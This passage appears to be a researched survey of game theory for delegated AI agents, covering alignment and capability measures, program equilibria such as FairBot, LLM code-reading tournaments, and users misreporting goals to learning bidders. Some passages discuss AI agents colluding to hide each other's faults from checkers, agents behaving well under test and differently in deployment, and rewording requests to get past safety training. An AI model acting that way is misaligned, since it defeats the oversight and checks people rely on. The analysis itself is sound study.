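welfare regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*W* − *E*)] + *R*

- The sum covers misalignment between agents and their principals. Each principal's stake *m̂*ᵢ is the size of their payoffs after centring, which is 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben, so a misaligned agent counts for more if its principal has more to lose. *K* is a constant that depends on the choice of distance, and it equals 1 for the largest gap.
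- *E* − *F* covers individual mistakes. It is the most that the agents' own errors can take off their average in the worst equilibrium.
- (1 − CC)(*W* − *E*) is the part of the price of anarchy that the agents fail to avoid.
- *r* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. If the conversion rate differs between principals, as with the charging point, no single *r* is right for everyone, and the remainder *R* covers the error. *R* can be made zero if the rates are equal or if the agents' collective alignment is perfect.

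We can check the theorem on the two cars. With both on the autobahn, the misalignment term is 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 2.33. Neither car makes a mistake, so *E* − *F* is zero. Following the appendix's suggestion, we set *r* to the principals' total stakes divided by the agents', which is 4/6 here. The failure to cooperate and the remainder then add about 0.67 each. The bound is about 3.67, which is above the passengers' actual regret of 2.5.

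The theorem holds, but its bound isn't useful in this game, because the passengers' average can't fall below 1.5 and so their regret can't exceed 3.5 anyway. The theorem is more useful as a list of what has to go right, since the principals get their best possible average if every term is zero. A large bound doesn't mean they will do badly.

Even when the scores are known exactly, the outcome can vary considerably. In the appendix, Sourbut and colleagues consider cars with individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5, which guarantees the cars an average of at least 3.5. If the cars average exactly 3.5, the passengers average between 3.75 and 4.56 when Ana's car takes the beachfront more often, and at most 2.83 when Ben's does.

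A separate bound uses collective alignment to limit the gap between the best average players can reach and the ideal average, in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. Each car does best when alone on the autobahn, so the ideal average is 6, but the best they can reach is 4. The bound equals this gap of 2, so it is tight here. No amount of skill would close the gap, because the cars can't both be alone on the autobahn.

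The term for individual mistakes can be large even when each mistake is small. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose X. If one chooses Y, the other can get 0.010 from X, 0.009 from Y or nothing from Z. When both choose Y, each gets 90% of what it could get given the other's choice, yet both lose more than 99% of what they would have had if both had chosen X, and neither could recover much of it by switching alone. Sourbut and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small failures of individual capability can destroy almost all of the welfare in some games, though they add that the losses are much smaller in many others. In the car example, an occasional mistake by one car raises the cars' average payoff, because it leaves the other alone on the autobahn.

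### Experiments on random games

To test how much each measure matters in typical cases, Sourbut and colleagues varied one at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, and recorded the principals' average payoff across the outcomes that the agents' capabilities allowed. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment also limited the principals' payoffs when everything else was nearly perfect.

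They repeated this with up to 1,000 outcomes per game and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the theorem's bounds became looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. The experiments considered only strategies without randomisation, because no known method could find all the approximate equilibria of large games when randomisation was allowed.

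These results describe games with randomly drawn payoffs, which are not much like negotiations. When a buyer and a seller haggle, a better price for one is a worse price for the other, and the agents have to find the few deals that suit both. I would not assume that alignment is also more important in negotiations.

Another experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from limited data. It used 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes each. The observer saw a sample of outcomes, along with what each was worth to every agent and principal. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because the observer can compare the payoffs in the sample. To judge capability, the observer also has to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and agents who always play the same way may never reveal it.

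Sourbut and colleagues partly solve this by assuming that no payoff is negative and watching the agents act both alone and together. They then divide the lowest group average by the highest to get an upper limit on collective capability. This limit can be far too high. If the cars have no collective capability, an observer might still see averages from 3 to 4 and conclude only that it is at most 0.75.

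The observer in this experiment also had data on the agents' payoffs, which real principals lack. Nobody has such data for a language model, so anyone using the four measures again faces the doubts about AI models' preferences that an analysis of the principals alone can avoid.

### Beyond one car per passenger

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent, that no agent serves two principals, and that principals never act for themselves. They list relaxing these assumptions as future work, along with extending the model to games that unfold over time. They also leave out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent.

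If Ana could take the wheel, she would choose the beachfront and get 4 instead of 2. Buying a car that shared her preferences would have the same result. In both cases Ben would also get his best outcome, so the passengers' regret would disappear without any change to Ben's car or to the cars' ability to cooperate. The misalignment is a lasting problem only if Ana doesn't notice it or can't do anything about it.

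In other games, principals can benefit from choosing misaligned agents. When two firms compete on price, both owners earn more by delegating to managers who are reluctant to sell than by setting prices themselves. A low individual alignment score may therefore be part of a successful strategy, and a regulator would be wrong to treat every low score as a fault. The theorem is consistent with this because it gives only an upper limit on regret.

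Later research has addressed some of these gaps with other methods. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) studies a supervising AI agent that hands parts of a task to several specialised agents, so a single principal has many agents. It focuses on two things the supervisor can't see: what kind of agent it is using and what that agent does after receiving the task.

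*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) asks when it is rational to delegate to an AI system whose alignment and capability are both uncertain. It criticises classic economic models for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias. The paper's setting is closer to Ana's position when she gets into the car, because she doesn't know that the car's individual alignment is 1/3 and has to decide whether to let it drive before she can find out.

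## Programs that read each other before they play

Ana's conditional instruction in the dataset swap worked only because Ben read it before he wrote his own. If they write at the same time and each tells an agent to check the other's file before sending its own, neither agent ever sends anything. They can avoid this deadlock by using computer programs, because one program can take the text of another as its input. Both principals can then commit at the same time, and each commitment can still depend on the other.

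In a program game, each principal submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The managers' contracts in the 1980s models were also visible, but they rewarded only profit and sales, whereas a program's behaviour can depend on the rival's program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

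McAfee, in *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984), and Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), each described a program that makes cooperation stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) returned to this program and gave the idea its name.

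If Ana and Ben both submit it, each gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects, so he gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. To get the 5, his program would have to defect while Ana's cooperates, but he can't change what his program does without changing its text. No other program gets him more than 3, and the same is true for Ana.

The rule requires the program to contain a copy of itself to compare with. This is possible, though it sounds circular, because programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

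The main weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space breaks the arrangement. So does writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which expresses the same rule in a different order. In either case the programs are no longer identical, so both defect. Ana and Ben could agree on a text beforehand, but this gets harder when separate teams write long programs at different times.

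Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a population of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves to a war between incompatible cliques. A principal could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to judge each one in advance, and the list would miss any that nobody thought of.

### Cooperating on proof

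Ana would do better with a program that responds to what Ben's program does, however he has written it. The obvious design is to run Ben's program and copy its move, but if Ben's program does the same with hers, neither ever finishes. Checking which pairs of moves are consistent with both copying rules wouldn't help either, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit.

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot that avoids the loop. Instead of running its opponent, FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

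Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. Their cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then has three steps:

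1. If *P* is provable, there is a proof that Ana's program cooperates and a proof that Ben's does. Each program would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
2. The first step uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too. It can therefore prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

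Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. It holds even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A search through all possible proofs might never end, but Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works for programs that check only proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

What a program tries to prove greatly affects the outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous than FairBot, yet two copies of it defect against each other, because the same argument now applies to the statement "both programs defect". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the open question of what happens when this program meets a length-limited FairBot. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates,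 so the cooperating program's principal gets the worst payoff in the game.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so its principal gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, which gets its principal the 5, but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

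### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of simulating the opponent's program and used a little randomness to prevent the endless loop. His program cooperates with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move.

If Ana and Ben both submit this program, hers may simulate his, which may simulate hers, and so on. At each level, the program has a probability *e* of cooperating without running another simulation, which ends the chain. Each program above it then copies the move of the program it simulated, so both submitted programs are certain to cooperate. This takes an average of 1/*e* runs each, or ten if *e* is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous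 move.

Suppose Ben instead submits a program that always defects. Ana's program cooperates with probability *e*, which gives him 5, and otherwise copies his defection, which gives him 1. His average payoff is 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*, which is less than the 3 he gets by cooperating whenever *e* is below one half. If *e* is 0.1, for example, he averages 1.4.

But Ben has subtler options. He could submit a program that cooperates with probability *q*, and Ana's program would then cooperate with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. If the programs make their random choices independently, Ben's average payoff is

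1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*²

This equals 3 when *q* is 1, whatever the value of *e*. When *e* is 0.4, always defecting gives Ben only 2.6, but cooperating five times out of six gives him about 3.02, so he has a small incentive to cheat. Full cooperation is Ben's best choice only if *e* is at most one third. The formula covers every program Ben could submit that finishes running, because any such program cooperates against Ana's with some probability.

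The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game where defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, and the limit there is two thirds. Ana has reason to keep *e* well below the limit because a smaller *e* reduces her loss against a defector, but lowering *e* also lengthens the chain of simulations.

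In the same note, Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if its second test allows for the probability *e*. Ana and Ben can therefore choose different designs from this group without consulting each other and still get 3 each. The program that looks for exact copies of itself defects against all three.

With a third principal, Carla, each program has two others to simulate. If *e* is below one half, every run then starts more than one further run on average, and the process may never end. Simulating just one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always work either. If Ana's program simulates Ben's and the result is defection, Ben's program could be cheating or punishing Carla's for cheating, so Ana's program can't determine which one to punish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based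 Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of it, so the process has to end.

### Too many equilibria

Program equilibria can support outcomes other than cooperation. Game theorists call a result a "folk theorem" if it shows that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz proved one for program games. Under this theorem, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, and each player must get at least the payoff that the others could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1, because Ana can always secure 1 by defecting and Ben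 can always stop her getting more by defecting too.

The proof extends the exact-copy trick. Each program carries out its part of an agreed plan if the other program's text is the expected one, and punishes otherwise. Suppose the plan is that Ana always cooperates and Ben cooperates 60% of the time. She averages 1.8 and he averages 3.8. Ana still can't gain by submitting a different program, because Ben's would then always defect and she would get at most 1. The plan could even have Ben cooperate only a third of the time, which would give him 4.33 and leave Ana with exactly 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

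Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments in general in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Company bylaws or a government's constitution could play the same role as a program, if outsiders can read and rely on them. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends this work to players with private information, such as a seller's lowest acceptable price, using programs that can disclose that information conditionally.

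Because of this flexibility, the principals now have to choose among the equilibria. Ana would like the 60% plan with the roles reversed. If each principal submits the version that favours them, the texts don't match and both get 1, much as Schelling's two letter writers lose their sale when their binding offers conflict. They could negotiate over which program to submit, but they may have hoped to leave that bargaining to their agents. Safe Pareto improvements are an attempt to help both sides without making them choose an equilibrium.

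The sturdier designs support only part of this range. Cooper and colleagues show that Oesterheld's original program supports far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and that no simulation-based program can support them all without shared random numbers. This may matter little in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where a payoff of 3 each is an obvious target. Two firms negotiating a price often have no such target, and a program that is good at recognising cooperation doesn't settle which price counts as cooperative.

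### Programs by people and by language models

In 2013, users of the online forum LessWrong held an open Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. The organisers of a successor tournament in 2014 gave the programming language a built-in way to simulate opponents safely.

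Oesterheld told Filan about similar problems in a tournament that he dated to about 2014. Many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code, and he thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where people could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. He realised afterwards that he should have picked one program as a favourite, bet on it, and submitted others that cooperated only with it. The principals were therefore playing a different game, with different payoffs, from the Prisoner's Dilemma that their programs played.

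Language models have since made it much easier to write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models could read them. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public code library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string. Some weaker models did well only when told to reason step by step, which raised Mistral Small's score from 40.2% to 79.7%.

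An error rate of 12% need not ruin cooperation. If Ana's program mistook a defector for a cooperator that often, the defector would average about 1.5, still much less than 3. But people in a real negotiation might write programs to deceive a reader, which nobody did for the library. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at both reading and disguising code.

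The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy saw the opponent's code and results from earlier stages, then wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. The program also received the opponent's current code when it ran. The researchers gave the copies one of three goals: maximise your payoff, do so without deception or exploitation, or do so with deception where it helps. They repeated each pairing ten times.

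One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the dataset swap. The other was the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In both games, all three types generally earned the most against the type told to avoid deception. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents.

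The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler over time and settled on variations of tit for tat, which doesn't require access to the opponent's code. Much of the cooperation in this experiment may be due to repeated play, so the experiment is only weak evidence that models can cooperate by reading each other's programs.

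Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked which goal would spread if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisation took over the whole population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population with the honest goal and a population with the deceptive goal were both stable. This comes close to a principal-level game in which people choose which goal to give their model. The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria. That description is too strong, because they compared only three goals, and a program equilibrium requires that no player can gain by switching to any other program.

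### When programs see only part of each other

Real principals rarely reveal everything about an agent. Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases between full and zero visibility. In their model, each program receives a probability for each program it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is above a threshold. More cautious programs have higher thresholds.

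One study tested eight simple programs, including FairBot under another name, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With full visibility, the game had equilibria with complete cooperation, partial cooperation and complete defection. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every population ended in complete cooperation.

With partial visibility, cooperation appeared abruptly. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 0.5, the threshold was 14% for signals based on behaviour and 7% for signals based on code. When programs required certainty, the threshold was full visibility.

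This looks like a partial answer to the problem of choosing an equilibrium, but the eight programs made the problem easier than usual. None was written to demand an unequal deal like Ben's 60% plan, so there was no conflict over whose favourite deal would win. The outcomes of some matchups also depend on an unsolved problem in logic, for which the researchers assumed an answer. Under the opposite answer, visibility still helps cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

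Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation here. Developers may ask AI agents to check each other's work, and two agents that cooperate by hiding each other's faults defeat the purpose. Rival sellers who keep prices high by reading each other's programs would also be cooperating at their customers' expense. In such cases, the people who set the rules may prefer to limit what agents can learn about each other.

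### Can a prompt or a model's weights serve as code?

The programs in these theorems are usually a few lines long. An agent built on a language model consists of a prompt, the software around it and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply to such agents, with the prompts as programs and the models as their interpreters. Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the things that could serve as programs.

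For agents built on neural networks, simulation is the most promising approach, because Ana can run Ben's model without understanding it. If she has the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, she can see what his agent does. Proof is far less promising. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Even for toy programs, Duclaux and colleagues' machine-checked proofs run to about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote.

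Ben may also have good reasons to refuse. His provider is unlikely to hand over the weights of a commercial model. And if Ana could run a perfect copy of his agent before a price negotiation, she could try hundreds of offers on it and find the worst one for Ben that it would accept. Oesterheld suggests that trading firms hide their algorithms for a similar reason. One firm's gain is usually another's loss, so they benefit little from openness.

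A prompt is easier to share and much easier to read. Glass tested nine short strategies written in plain English. In the game, one player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the deciding player's. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. When both strategies were "share if and only if the other would share with me", the model chose to share, although mutual refusal would have been just as consistent. Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of FairBot cooperate, but here sharing depended on the model's judgment, which isn't guaranteed to give the same result every time.

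This worked because a single trusted model read the true text of both strategies and carried them out. In an ordinary negotiation, Ben could show Ana a friendly prompt and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both principals can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes any move they like, only the equilibria of the base game remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

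Letting Ana test Ben's agent doesn't fully solve this either, because the agent could behave well on questions that look like tests and differently in the real negotiation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers a more modest kind of evidence, a measure of how similar the two agents are. That might suit agents built on the same model, but the same model can behave very differently with different prompts.

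Principals could instead ask their models to write short programs, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, and publish only the programs. The programs would be readable and testable, unlike the models that wrote them, but they suit simple bids and swaps better than open-ended conversation. For conversations, a provider could run both agents and show each principal the other's real prompt. Both principals would then have to trust the provider to run the prompts it displays and to treat both customers fairly.

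## Users who misreport their goals to their own learning agents

An advertiser competing for space on a web page types a few numbers into a website, such as what a click is worth to her, and a program then bids for her in thousands of auctions, learning as it goes. She doesn't read her competitors' bidding programs. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that she can often do better by entering false numbers, even if the program perfectly pursues whatever she says she wants.

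In this model, each user makes one report to an agent. The agents then play the base game repeatedly, and each tries to maximise its user's payoff as the report describes it. Each user's actual payoff depends on their true values. Since the agents make every move in the base game, a user's only move in the principal-level game is the report.

### Agents that minimise regret

An agent's regret is the payoff it would have got by sticking to the best single action throughout, minus the payoff it did get. Suppose Ana's agent earned $300 over 1,000 auctions, and the best constant bid, 40 cents, would have earned $350 against the same rival bids. The agent's regret is then $50, or 5 cents per auction. A regret-minimising agent is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

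The standard example of a regret-minimising algorithm is multiplicative weights. It gives each action a weight and chooses one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it raises the weights of the actions that would have done well and lowers the others. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large advertising auctions in which the bids mostly look like those of regret-minimising bidders.

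Unlike tit for tat, such an agent never rewards or punishes another agent. It also measures its regret against the other agent's actual moves, as if they would have been the same whatever it did. But the other agent is learning too, so its moves depend on how Ana's agent behaves. Ana, unlike her agent, can take this into account when she chooses her report.

Kolumbus and Nisan call a game **manipulation-free** if honest reports by all users form a Nash equilibrium of the users' game, meaning that no user can gain by lying while everybody else is honest.

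To find out which games have this property, Kolumbus and Nisan need to know how the agents play in the long run. Regret-minimising agents may never settle on fixed moves, but their long-run pattern of play always approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained by switching to one fixed action. Because many games have a lot of these equilibria, they studied three classes of games that have only one, or whose average play provably approaches the Nash equilibrium.

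### Where lying pays

When two firms compete by choosing quantities, a user can gain by misreporting her firm's costs to her own agent. In one example, each unit costs 1/2 to make, and each firm earns 1/36 if both users report this cost truthfully. If only one user misreports, giving a cost of 3/8, her profit rises to 1/32. In equilibrium, however, both report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than if both had been truthful.

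Understating a cost by some amount changes an agent's behaviour exactly as a sales bonus of that amount per unit changes a manager's. This game is the earlier duopoly in different units. Multiplying its prices and quantities by 120 turns the three profits into the earlier duopoly's 400, 450 and 288.

A user's lie to a learning agent can work even if it stays private, whereas a secret bonus was useless to an owner because the rival's manager could not respond to it. The rival's learning agent can adjust to the lying user's firm without seeing the report, because it sees that firm's output each round. The user does have to leave the lie in place long enough for the other agent to adapt.

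Quantity competition is manipulation-free only when one firm would produce nothing anyway, or when both have costs of zero and so can't report anything lower. Lying doesn't always hurt both firms, because a firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes understate them so far that the rival leaves the market, and it then earns at least as much as it would have with honest reports.

Another class is dominance-solvable games, where we can find the only equilibrium by repeatedly deleting strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. These games look too simple to manipulate. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, one player, whom we can call Ana, has these payoffs:

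| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Ana plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

Ana gets 1 more from playing bottom than top, whatever Ben does. Ben prefers left if she plays bottom and right if she plays top. If both report their goals honestly, their agents therefore settle on bottom and left, and Ana gets 2.

If Ana tells her agent that the outcome of top and left is worth 5 to her instead of 1, bottom is no longer always better than top under her reported payoffs. Her agent ends up playing top half of the time, and Ben's agent responds by playing right three quarters of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3, and it approaches 3.5 as she exaggerates more. Ben can then gain by misreporting one of his own payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, Ana gets close to 3 and Ben close to 4, which is more than either gets with honest reports.

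More generally, a player with a dominant strategy gains by lying if she would choose a different strategy when moving first and the other player replied to it. The report format must also let her express the lie. The dataset swap doesn't meet the first condition, because Ben's agent would defect anyway, so it is manipulation-free.

The last class consists of games like matching pennies, in which one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose Ana wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. A win usually pays 1, but Ana gets 2 for a match on heads, and Ben gets 3 if he shows heads and she shows tails. The loser always loses 1. When both report honestly, Ana averages 1/5 and Ben averages 1/3.

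If Ana claims that a match on heads is worth only 1 to her, Ben's agent shows heads half of the time instead of two fifths of the time. She wins her favourite prize more often and averages 1/3. Ben can also gain by lying, but when both users choose their best lies, their averages return to 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in all games of this class with two actions per player. They also prove that such a game is manipulation-free only if its equilibrium stays the same when the players swap roles.

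### Auctions with learning bidders

The highest bidder pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Bidding one's true value is best only under the second-price rule, as with Rosenschein and Zlotkin's telephone carriers, so textbooks treat the second-price auction as the honest format. A companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), found that learning agents can reverse which format encourages honesty.

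Suppose two multiplicative-weights agents bid in a long series of second-price auctions, and their users report values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the second agent gets nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5 instead of converging to 0.5. In the simulations, the winner pays about 0.27 on average.

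A user whose true value is 0.4 can gain by misreporting it to her agent. If her rival reports 0.5, she always loses when she is honest, but if she reports 1 she always wins and makes a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the person who values it less.

In a first-price auction, the losing agent can still learn to bid higher, because it would profit from outbidding the winner whenever the winning bid is below its own user's reported value. This pushes the bids up until the user with the higher report wins and pays about as much as the other user reported. For the users, this works like a second-price auction on their reported values, so neither can gain by lying to her own agent.

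Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents that rarely choose an action that has clearly done worse than another, and they assume that the pattern of bids converges. They note that one could design other regret-minimising agents that settle on lower prices. The result also fails in their model of a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks. If both users truly value a click at 1, in equilibrium one reports an extremely high value and the other reports about 0.54. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both users are honest. If both report very high values, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations well but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive from theory.

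*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) showed that the second-price result is fragile too, because it depends on how fast the agents learn. If the losing agent adjusts its bids sufficiently faster than the winning one, it learns to bid its reported value before the winner shuts it out. The problem also goes away if values change at random from round to round, because each agent then wins often enough to keep learning.

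Aggarwal and colleagues also show that the seller can remedy this by running a second-price auction most of the time and occasionally a randomised auction in which any bid other than the true value is strictly worse for the bidder. For example, she could pick a bidder at random, draw a random price, and sell if the bid is above it. The losing agent then keeps getting feedback and learns to bid what its user reported, so in the long run users gain almost nothing by lying.

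Agents that use Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action just taken, seem to restore the textbook ranking. Aggarwal and colleagues cite simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz and by Rawat in which such agents colluded in first-price auctions and bid truthfully in second-price ones. I would therefore not advise an advertiser to report honestly unless she knows how the agents learn as well as the auction format.

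### Agents that pay each other

Besides choosing what goals to report, users may be able to have their agents pay other agents. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user can tell her agent to make payments that depend on what happens in each round, using the user's own money.

In the dataset swap, if the payoffs are amounts of money, Ana could tell her agent to pay 1.1 whenever Ben's agent sends the real file. Her agent still does best by sending junk. Ben's agent now gets 1.1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. Ana ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 and Ben with 1.1, so both do better than with 1 each. Their total is still lower than if both agents cooperated.

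Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a wide range of games, if no user is making payments to the others, at least one would gain by starting to. With only two players, equilibrium payments leave neither worse off than they would be without payments. But the seller in an auction isn't one of these players, and she can lose almost all her revenue.

In a second-price auction, the user with the highest value instructs her agent to pay a tiny amount to every rival agent that bids zero, and to pay a ruinous penalty if it ever bids anything but her true value. The penalty commits her agent to that bid, much as the bet commits Schelling's house buyer. The rivals' agents learn that they can't win at a profit, so they bid zero and take the tiny payment. She gets the item for almost nothing, and the seller's revenue falls to zero.

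Payments between agents can also reduce the seller's revenue in a first-price auction, even though users may still have no reason to misreport their values. Suppose two users have values of 1 and 0.5. Without payments, the seller gets about 0.5 per auction. With payments, the first user does best to pay the second 0.25 whenever the second user's agent bids zero. The users' average payoffs are then about 0.56 and 0.25, which leaves the seller at most 0.19.

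### A general condition for honest reports

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, looks for one condition that covers all such cases. Dube defines an agent's within-range regret as the difference in the user's payoff between the action the agent chooses after an honest report and the best action that any other report could have made it choose. Honesty is the user's best policy exactly when this regret is zero.

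Suppose an agent in a first-price auction bids whatever value its user reports. An honest user never makes a profit, so she should report less than her true value. In a second-price auction, the same agent gives her no reason to lie. Regret-minimising agents create the opposite incentives, and Dube concludes that the incentive to lie depends on the agent as well as the auction format.

The condition follows almost immediately from the definitions, and Dube says it generalises and renames Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal. The condition takes the other agents' behaviour as given. In the quantity game, an agent that makes the best reply to the rival's current output has zero within-range regret, yet its user gains by lying because the rival's output changes in response. To apply the condition there, we would have to treat the rival's whole learning process as part of the rules of the game.

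Dube then considers guardrails, which are limits that somebody places on an agent's actions. According to his trilemma, a guardrail can't have all three of these properties:

- It is binding, meaning that an honest report no longer leads to the user's best action.
- It is truthful, meaning that the user can't gain by lying.
- It preserves capability, meaning that some report still leads to the user's best action.

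A user should misreport her goals if an honest report doesn't lead her agent to the best action but another report does. Suppose a user's best bid is half her true value of 200, but a rule caps bids at 40% of the value she reports. An honest report limits her agent to 80, so she reports 250, which raises the cap to 100, and her agent bids that amount. A fixed cap of 40 would give her no reason to lie, but it would also prevent her agent from bidding 100.

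Dube suggests that the safety training of language models works in a similar way. If the training changes a model's answer but a reworded request would still get the answer the user wanted, users have an incentive to reword. The best answer here is the one that is best for the user, however, and developers intend the loss of capability when they try to stop a model from helping with a crime.

The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, so referees may not have checked its proofs. The main proofs are short enough for a reader to check, but the experimental results warrant more caution.

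Dube tested 25 language models from five companies as bidders in a first-price auction. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half the client's value. Without telling the models, Dube used software to reduce the part of any bid above 40 by 60%. With all 25 models, clients could gain by exaggerating, typically by reporting about 1.8 times their true value. If the model always bid half the reported value, a client with a value of 200 would make an average profit of about 29 by reporting honestly and about 33 by reporting 380.

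Seventeen of the models did that, apart from a ceiling of 300, so their result mostly follows arithmetically from the cap. Dube acknowledges that he imposed the cap himself and that it had nothing to do with the models' safety training. A follow-up with five models is more informative. When Dube showed them a menu of allowed bids instead of altering their bids afterwards, four chose the best one, and their clients had no reason to lie. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high, so its clients had reason to understate their values. When he gave the models the formula for the cap and let them work out their own bids, only two got close to the best one.

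### Agents instructed in words

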